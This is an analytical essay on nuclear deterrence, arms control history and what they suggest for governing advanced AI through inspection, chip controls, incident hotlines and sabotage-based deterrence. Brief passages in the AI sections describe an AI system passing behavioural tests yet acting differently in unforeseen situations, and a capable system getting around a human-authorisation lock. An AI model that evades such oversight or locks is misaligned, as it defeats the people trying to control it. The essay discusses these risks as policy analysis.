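Psychologists call it psychic numbing when people's emotional response fails to keep pace with the number of victims. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) looked for it in choices about nuclear weapons. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults from a paid online panel, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Participants read a mock news article about a then-hypothetical war with Iran. In the article, the United States would eventually win on the ground, but it could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

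The researchers varied the expected American and Iranian deaths. Some versions of the article said that continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, while others gave no figure. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Averaged over all versions, 31.6% of participants preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million, so twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. The gap was wider when more American lives were at stake. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50% supported the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 35.9% when it would kill 2 million.

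Later in the survey, participants could choose the smaller strike, the larger strike, or the ground war, which had been an option from the start and would have killed far fewer people than either strike. Among those who had at first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. Many of them now chose the strike that would kill 100,000, and some explained that it was better than killing 2 million.

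This is good evidence that people's judgements respond weakly to very large death tolls, but much weaker evidence about why they tolerate a standing risk of nuclear war. The participants were deciding whether to kill foreigners to save American soldiers, whereas people who live under deterrence are in danger themselves. Numbing may not fully explain even the participants' choices. Those who held at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held none or one. Some said they wanted to punish Iran, and they may have understood perfectly well how many people would die.

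### Fear without priority

Surveys show a great deal of fear of nuclear war, which suggests that people did not simply fail to notice the danger. In the 1980s large minorities of Americans thought nuclear war likely within ten years, and most Americans expected that such a war would kill them. The psychologist Susan Fiske combined people's estimates of the chance of war with their estimates of dying in it. In a passage Rendall quotes, she concluded that they were in effect giving themselves "about one chance in three of dying from a nuclear attack".

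Yet few Americans gave the subject much thought, and many called it one of the country's most important problems only for a few years in the middle of the decade. In a 1986 study, Howard Schuman and colleagues looked for the reason by asking people who had ranked another danger to the country above nuclear war to explain their answer. The most common explanation was that nuclear war was "something to worry about for the distant future", while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were a problem "here and now". Others said they could do nothing about nuclear war.

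Two researchers at the University of New Hampshire found the same gap among their students. Forty-four percent put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. More than half took part in a social or political cause, such as human rights or the environment, but only 12% did anything related to the nuclear arms race.

The fear outlasted the Cold War. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans estimated the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them during their lifetimes at close to 50%. This figure is not comparable with Fiske's one in three, since an attack can affect people without killing them, and Rendall thinks the answers also reflect fear of terrorism. But in mid-2022, a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived talk of nuclear war, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

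Asking people about nuclear war may also create some of the fear that surveys measure. Rendall mentions European research in which 39% of people agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed at least partly with both statements, and they may have felt afraid only when asked.

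These surveys make it hard to say that the public accepted a small risk in exchange for peace, because many people thought the risk was large. They lacked a reason to deal with it in any given year rather than later.

### A front-loaded good

Postponing the problem can also benefit the people who do it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls fossil fuels a front-loaded good, because people enjoy the benefits now while most of the harm falls on later generations. Rendall argues that nuclear deterrence is also front-loaded. People alive today get the status and whatever protection from conventional war the weapons provide. A nuclear war may not come until after they die, and much of the damage would then fall on people not yet born.

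Rendall had put the point more sharply fifteen years earlier in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (2007), where he wrote that deterrence "buys us a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves every generation after a war to clear up the damage. He argued that relying on deterrence is foolish if it does not reduce the risk of war, and that if it does, the living are exploiting their descendants.

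An invented example shows when this conflict arises. Suppose that deterrence gives each thirty-year generation 20 units of benefit. A nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to the generation that suffers it and 20 units to each of the next 25 generations, for a total of 600.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance within 30 years | Expected cost to the living | Expected cost to everyone | Who gains from keeping the weapons, at a benefit of 20? |
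|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 9 | The living, and humanity as a whole |
| 0.5% | 14% | 14 | 84 | Only the living |
| 1% | 26% | 26 | 156 | Nobody |

In the middle row, a generation that considers only itself keeps the weapons, and so does the next, because it faces the same figures. Each generation has an 86% chance of avoiding war, but the chance that ten in a row avoid it is only 22%.

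In this example, the interests of the living and of later generations conflict only if the annual risk is between about 0.11% and 0.74%. Below that range, deterrence is worth the risk even when later generations are counted. Above it, deterrence harms the living as well, so selfishness cannot explain why they continue it. Rendall roughly estimates that the annual risk is nearer one in a hundred than one in a million, which is too imprecise to show whether it falls within the range. At the upper end of his estimate, he has to rely on the psychological explanations.

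Later generations also benefit from deterrence. If it prevented a world war in 1960, it also spared the children and grandchildren of those who would have fought. The benefits are therefore less concentrated on the living than they are in the example. Still, the usual defence of deterrence tends to leave later generations out. Rendall suspects that this omission is why so many people fear a few weapons in the hands of a "rogue state" more than the American and Russian arsenals, which could do far more lasting damage.

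In 2007 he wanted Russia and the United States to make deep cuts to their arsenals, Britain and France to consider disarming, and other states not to acquire the bomb, but he did not call for abolition. He argued that a small arsenal should deter an attack as reliably as a large one and would pass on less danger.

### Why every government can wait

Politicians have an even shorter horizon than voters. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the chance that nuclear war begins during a four-year term is about 2%. A leader who reduces that chance to 1% will probably get no credit, because almost nobody can tell whether the policy prevented a war or none was coming anyway. Leaders are rewarded sooner for reducing inflation or crime.

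The problem also looks insoluble. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a Norwegian town whose residents knew that climate change threatened their way of life but did almost nothing about it, and she attributed much of their passivity to a feeling of powerlessness. Rendall thinks something similar happens with nuclear weapons. Americans and Russians tell pollsters that they would like all countries to disarm together but doubt that it can happen, largely because they expect other countries to prevent it. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping their country's nuclear weapons, so fear does not necessarily increase support for disarmament.

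Governments can respond with half-measures. They negotiate and announce ambitious goals, but the leaders who set those goals have usually left office by the time anyone can see that the goals were missed. Each delay can be sensible on its own, since one more year adds little risk, but the same reasoning applies the next year.

### The failed plans of 1946

Governments tried to deal with the bomb early, when doing so should have been easiest. Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses this history to explain how a technology that threatens humanity's existence comes into use and then becomes very hard to remove. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Many leading scientists and some politicians tried to persuade people to see the bomb this way after 1945. In Rendall's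 account, they half persuaded President Truman, while Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the first detailed plan. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer strongly influenced the group. The consultants recognised that much of the same material and equipment could serve either a power station or a bomb. If each country ran its own plants, international inspectors would have to prove what a government intended to do with them. They therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants. A secret national plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose. If a country seized one of the authority's plants,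 the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it could build bombs.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state be able to veto it in the Security Council. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then agree on controls, and the veto would remain. Each government was asking the other to take the first large risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

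The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and no other country had any. By the time both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and the danger to civilisation was plain, removing the weapons had become much harder. Armed forces, laboratories and companies had an interest in keeping them, and American allies relied on them for protection. Disarmament had also become harder to verify, because a country that had produced bomb material for years could hide some of it. The Soviet government acknowledged this problem in a disarmament proposal in 1955.

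This process is called lock-in. Walker (2020) prefers the term nuclear "embeddedness" and lists others that social scientists use for such resistance to change, including entrapment and path dependence. Rendall's history also illustrates a dilemma named after the British scholar David Collingridge. As *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains, people cannot manage a technology well at first because they know too little about its risks. Later they know more, but by then groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed and obstruct control.

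The bomb fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) point out that Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, told Truman in April 1945, before the first test, that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". But nine atomic bombs could not destroy civilisation, and scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, so people in 1946 could reasonably disagree about how great the danger would become. Even if Truman had known how great it would become, he would not have known whether Stalin would keep an agreement.

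### Whether there was any alternative

Political realists think states must look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. They offer a simpler explanation, which is that governments understood the danger but had no feasible way to remove it. On this view, governments were not procrastinating, and better psychology would have changed nothing.

Rendall replies that disarmament would be feasible under an international government strong enough to enforce it, and that states have not created one because they value other things more, especially their sovereignty. He also thinks realism has trouble explaining why states, if they want security above all, are content with an arrangement that will eventually end in catastrophe.

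This reply does not fully answer the realists. Two rivals may both prefer world government to nuclear war and still be unable to create one, because neither trusts the other to accept the new government's authority. The 1946 disagreement over who should act first was this kind of problem. Calling the outcome a matter of priorities makes it sound as if one government could have changed it alone.

Rendall's case is stronger for measures that do not require a world government. The United States and Russia still keep missiles on high alert and could stand them down. Rendall also suggests that states consider forms of deterrence that would not cause nuclear winter, and refuges and stockpiles that would help part of civilisation survive. Realists can object that taking missiles off alert might expose them to a first strike. But a government can store food whatever its rivals do, so realism does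 not explain why such measures get so little attention, if Rendall is right that they do.

The end of the Cold War is another test, because distrust was then at its lowest. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was deeply worried about nuclear war and made dramatic offers to the West. In Rendall's account, Western governments put less effort into building a lasting peace than they had into winning the Cold War, and NATO expanded towards Russia instead. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that the liberal international order gave priority to maintaining the nuclear order over removing the threat. Others would blame Russia more for the later breakdown. Either way, Western European countries had already gone from centuries of war to hardly imagining fighting one another, so political change on that scale is possible.

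Realism probably explains why nobody abolished nuclear weapons, and neglect probably explains why governments did so little to prepare for the failure of deterrence. Governments did take some steps to limit the danger. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes a long series of test bans, weapon-free zones and arms agreements, though how much effect they had is a separate question.

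### Acting on AI before dependence forms

Rendall thinks lock-in may happen with AI as well. People are starting to depend on the technology while they still disagree about how dangerous it will become. Companies reorganise their work around AI systems, investors need a return on the data centres they have paid for, and governments worry about falling behind their rivals. Each of these makes AI harder to restrict later, whatever people learn about its dangers. People who wait for conclusive evidence may therefore get it too late to act on it.

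Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a company five times as much money, except the top one, which blows up the ladder and kills everybody. Nobody knows where the top is. The next rung, like another year of nuclear deterrence, can always look worthwhile to someone who gives little weight to the future.

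The 1946 plans support early action less clearly than this suggests. The American and Soviet governments were negotiating within a year of the first bomb, before most of the interests that later protected the weapons existed, and they still failed to agree. Acting early made control easier, but it did not make the two governments trust each other. Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to act early with too much confidence, since rules designed for the wrong danger can become hard to change too. The dilemma most strongly supports measures that keep later choices open, such as being able to find out who is building the most powerful AI systems and to stop them if necessary.

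The argument from later generations may also work differently for AI. If the main danger lies in the next decade or two, most of the people who would suffer are already alive and have selfish reasons to prevent it. A company can still keep most of the profit from taking a risk that falls on the whole world. Rendall doubts that the danger would end once somebody had built a safe superintelligence, and if it continued for a long time, each generation could again leave it to the next.

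### Whether the public treats AI the same way

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show a gap much like the one that puzzled researchers in the 1980s. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults, 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Two weeks later, the AP-NORC Center, a polling group, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

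Gallup's poll gives a similar order, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). About eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). The prices and the war that worry these voters are immediate problems, as unemployment and inflation were in the 1980s.

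AI is still far from a neglected issue. The 35% of adults who named it in the AP-NORC poll are a substantial group, and politicians have an incentive to notice them. The poll can't show whether AI ranks higher than nuclear war did, because respondents could name several issues, whereas Schuman and colleagues studied which single danger people considered most important. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI, though that figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

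Much of the concern about AI involves harms that are nearer and more visible than extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). The availability heuristic would predict this focus on visible harms. AI could therefore become a leading political issue without extinction becoming one.

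The public seems less resigned about AI than it was about nuclear weapons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. People who doubted that disarmament was possible had little to ask of their politicians. People worried about AI can ask for laws on companies in their own country, though such laws would not by themselves restrain a foreign rival.

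Partisanship plays little part in Rendall's account but may matter more. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A party whose voters are worried has more reason to act, but if it passes a law without the other party's support, the other party may repeal it after the next election.

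Neither party yet has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on the issue by 42% to 29%, but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll taken the same month. Sixteen per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion about which party would handle AI better, compared with at most 6% on any of the other six issues.

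## The view that deliberate measures kept the risk low

Nye accepted nuclear deterrence only as long as governments kept working to make it safer. Defenders of arms control think governments did enough of that work to make the risk tolerable. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that limits on nuclear weapons have "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood of war. Dan Hendrycks drew a similar lesson when he released the 2023 statement on AI extinction. On this view, people could tolerate nuclear weapons because engineers, diplomats and inspectors kept reducing the danger, and similar work could reduce the danger from AI.

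### Which paths to war the measures closed

Electronic locks make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons harder. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher commanders. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong entries. Locks work only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. Locks also can't prevent a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

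The hotline was meant to correct misinformation and to keep misunderstandings between the two sides from making a crisis worse. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship.

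Missile submarines weaken the motive for a preemptive attack. An enemy cannot easily find them at sea, so a government that has them can wait to learn whether a warning is real. American missile submarines began patrols in 1960. But submarines also made unauthorised launch harder to rule out. Because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders, the United States did not require crews to receive a launch code from outside until the 1990s.

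The strategic arms treaties also addressed the motive to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If the missile inside carries ten warheads, the attacker uses two to destroy ten, which makes striking first attractive. If it carries one, the attacker uses up its own arsenal faster than its enemy's. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules and halved the number of the largest Soviet missiles, which carried ten warheads each. A successor treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles never took effect.

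The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave leaders more time. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, some of which could reach their targets in around ten minutes. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

Test bans are less directly connected to war. The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. A country can build a crude bomb without a test, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb. But it can hardly trust an untested compact warhead or hydrogen bomb, so a ban slows both the spread of advanced weapons and the race to improve them.

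The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits the number of countries that could start a nuclear war or draw others into one. States without the bomb promised not to acquire it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, and 25 states would form 300. Most of those pairs would not be enemies, but each additional arsenal would also add to the risk of an accident or theft.

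### How much credit the measures deserve

Nobody can observe how the years since 1945 would have gone without these measures, so "demonstrably" is too strong. The evidence is better for some of them than for others. Far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared. Inspections probably helped, but so did American alliances, since a country under American protection has less need for a bomb of its own.

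Several measures followed crises, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The hotline and the 1963 test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi bomb programme that inspectors had missed. Governments may learn from a scare, but because a crisis is unusually dangerous, the years after it would probably have been calmer anyway, so comparing 1962 with 1964 overstates the hotline's effect.

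Treaties also tend to come when relations are improving. Gorbachev's change of policy made the INF Treaty possible and would have made war less likely even without the treaty. Most of the reduction in warheads came in the 1990s, when the Cold War was over.

The most visible achievement of arms control is the 83% reduction in the world's nuclear warheads, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. This probably did more to limit how bad a nuclear war could be than to prevent one, since the chance that anyone uses a weapon depends more on crises, alert levels and warning systems.

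The size of the overall effect is very uncertain because nobody knows how much of the risk comes from each cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that the annual risk of nuclear war without safeguards would be 1%, made up of 0.2 percentage points from accidents and unauthorised launches, 0.3 from false warnings and 0.5 from leaders who deliberately escalate a conflict. Safeguards that removed 90% of the first two would lower the total to 0.55%. If false warnings instead made up 0.7 points and deliberate escalation only 0.1, the same safeguards would lower it to 0.19%.

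Safeguards may also weaken deterrence a little if, as Schelling thought, some threats work only because a crisis could get out of hand. Even so, locks and hotlines cost little, and it is easy to see how they help. The measures very likely lowered the risk, but the record cannot show whether they cut it by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

### What is left of arms control

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Most of the checking had already ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries last exchanged totals for September 2022, according to *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026).

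No binding agreement has replaced New START. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits informally for a year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered. Russia then said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. RFE/RL (2026), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". He wants limits on China's growing arsenal and on the shorter-range Russian weapons that New START left out. China replied that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

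On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated a statement Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, points out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that these three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. One small sign of movement was that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first, as the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk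 Reduction* (2026) observes.

The three arsenals differ much more in warheads than in the missiles and bombers that would carry them.

| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (September 2023) | 659 (September 2022) |
| Russia | about 4,400 (2026) | 540 (September 2022) |
| China | more than 600 (2026) | about 492 (2025) |

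The Russian warhead figure comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and the others from Lewis, who estimated the Chinese submarines and bombers himself. He proposes that each of the three countries promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and they could count one another's missiles and bombers by satellite, so China would not have to admit inspectors. The promise would not stop China from adding warheads, and Lewis offers it mainly to gain time for talks. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) puts inspections and shared information ahead of numerical limits. Lewis's plan is much easier to agree on, but it would not reveal how many warheads are on a rival's missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, has warned that Russia could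 quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States exceeded the old limits.

The long decline in the world's total number of nuclear warheads may soon end. The total fell by only 144 in 2025, while the number of deployed weapons rose, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arsenals, expects new warheads to enter stockpiles faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones.

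The halt in testing has lasted longer but is also in doubt. The CTBT has 188 signatories, but it has not taken effect because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Its monitoring stations already operate, but its inspectors can't demand to visit a suspicious site. The United States accuses China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, and the monitoring data neither confirm nor refute this, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Russia and China deny American accusations of secret testing. Trump has threatened to resume American tests, which stopped in 1992.

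Anyone who thinks these measures made the risk tolerable has to accept that it has become less tolerable as the measures have lapsed.

### Inspectors for AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear measures. The best known came in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Governments or companies would declare any project above a certain size. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, audit the developer's safety work and test the finished system, and the agency could restrict a system that failed.

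Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and look for missing amounts. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a neutron detector, because the warheads on the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons.

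Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anything equivalent exists for AI. No instrument can show what harm a model might later do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Behavioural tests help less than they seem to, since a system can pass every test and still act differently in a situation the testers did not think of.

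This objection is serious for an agency that certifies software as safe, but weaker for one that checks how much computing a developer uses. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and a great deal of electricity, which they can meter. Arms control negotiators made a similar compromise when they limited missiles and bombers, which satellites can see, partly because warheads are so easy to hide.

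But a limit on computing weakens as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could reach that ability with one twenty-seventh of the original amount, which might be well below the threshold for inspection. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspect far more ordinary projects as a result.

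Inspection also exposes secrets. Hatz summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to reveal to make it work, and so the more trust they needed. AI inspectors might have to examine the methods that give a company or country its lead.

### Chips in place of uranium

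The main physical obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is obtaining fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments control advanced AI chips much as they control fissile material. Governments would keep inventories of chips, monitor shipments and use features in the chips that reveal their location, so that terrorists and small hostile states could not assemble enough of them to build a dangerous AI system.

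Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, adds an incentive to join. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The main weakness of chip controls is that a finished model can be copied. Every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, but a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can skip the training and needs far fewer chips to run the model. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want strict security for the weights too. Security does not help if the developer of a powerful model publishes its weights, and chip controls could then only limit how many copies people run.

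Countries outside the group may also see the scheme as a way for rich states to keep their lead. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 partly for that reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They see no similar understanding about AI yet.

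### Hotlines and locks for AI

An incident hotline would be easier to set up. If an AI system run by one country's army or companies began attacking foreign networks by mistake, that country's government could quickly tell the affected governments that the attack was unintended and help them stop it. Fujimoto and Benz recommend such confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness without requiring anyone to give up a capability. They think formal limits on military AI may be premature while governments are still deciding how to use it.

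In 1967 Johnson knew where the American planes were going, so he could explain it. A government might not know that its AI system had malfunctioned, or might prefer to hide it. The government receiving the message would also have to decide whether a claimed accident was an excuse for a deliberate attack. A hotline for AI incidents therefore needs agreed rules on what to report and some way to share evidence. Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that both thought guardrails for AI were good, but the summit's declaration contained no such rules.

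Ding also considers "permissive action links for AI", which would block certain actions until a human authorised them. The idea is sound for a system with a narrow task. But a capable AI system, unlike a bomb, might find a way around its lock while pursuing its task, so the lock would have to be secure against the system as well as its users.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most ambitious proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state races to build superintelligence alone, its rivals fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks that spoil the training and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on the data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the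 great powers are already close to this situation, because data centres are easy to attack. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on which provocations would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside them.

Despite its name, MAIM resembles preventive war more than mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, and such an attack is usually unmistakable. Under MAIM, it threatens to attack a country that has not attacked anyone, because of what that country's computers may soon be able to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

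The danger of escalation makes the threat of sabotage hard to judge. Suppose sabotage has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, and a rival's success would be as bad as nuclear war. If sabotage always worked, a government should attack once it put the chance of a disastrous success above 5%. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be 10%. Two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had crossed the threshold, and neither could observe the other's estimate. A government that attacked too readily would start an unnecessary conflict, while one that was too cautious would let the project finish.

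Another difference is that hiding submarines makes nuclear deterrence more stable, because nobody can destroy them in a first strike, whereas hiding data centres would defeat MAIM, because nobody could sabotage them. States that feared sabotage would have good reason to bury, scatter or defend their computers, and might threaten to retaliate for attacks on them. Seth Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that such threats could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, but the threats would also protect the projects that MAIM is supposed to stop.

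Advanced AI could undo one of the older safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that it might make submarines detectable, which would bring back the pressure to fire first.

### Seventeen years to the first locks

The nuclear safeguards arrived slowly. Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons 17 years after Hiroshima, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow followed a year later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and the two superpowers signed START 46 years after. The number of warheads kept growing until 1986. If these measures made the risk tolerable, it was much less tolerable before they existed.

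Delays in adopting safeguards can account for much of the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk of nuclear war was 1% until safeguards reduced it to 0.2%. If the safeguards took 17 years to adopt, the chance of war over 80 years would be about 26%, and the first 17 years would account for more of that risk than the remaining 63. If they had taken five years, the chance would be about 18%.

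People who credit deliberate effort for nuclear survival therefore have little reason to be calm about AI unless they see a comparable effort under way. They do have a reason for hope, since rivals who deeply distrusted each other still agreed on some limits. Some of the earliest safeguards did not need a rival's consent. Kennedy ordered the locks on his own authority, and the US Navy built its submarines without a treaty. AI companies can likewise protect their models from theft, and governments can require tests and incident reports, without waiting for another country. The agreements between rivals took between 18 and 46 years, so a government that expects superintelligence much sooner than that needs to start negotiating before any AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

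## The view that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold

Proposals for AI inspectors, locks and deterrence assume that AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for similar tools to work. Some critics reject the comparison because they think it makes a useful technology look far more dangerous than it is. Others think it makes AI look too safe, because a warhead does nothing until somebody fires it, while an advanced AI system might act without orders.

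The disagreement affects the argument for calm as well as the treaties. If AI is much less dangerous than nuclear weapons, people can be calm about it without relying on the nuclear record. If it is much more dangerous, having survived the nuclear risk is no reason to expect to survive AI.

### A tool rather than a weapon

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and that rivalry between great powers drives its development, but they object to governing it like a bomb. A country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. They see no such line between peaceful and dangerous uses of AI, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

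People who hold this view draw too sharp a line between civilian and military nuclear technology. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also make bomb material, and this kind of overlap is why the State Department's consultants distrusted nationally run plants in 1946. But inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and they have no comparable test for an AI model.

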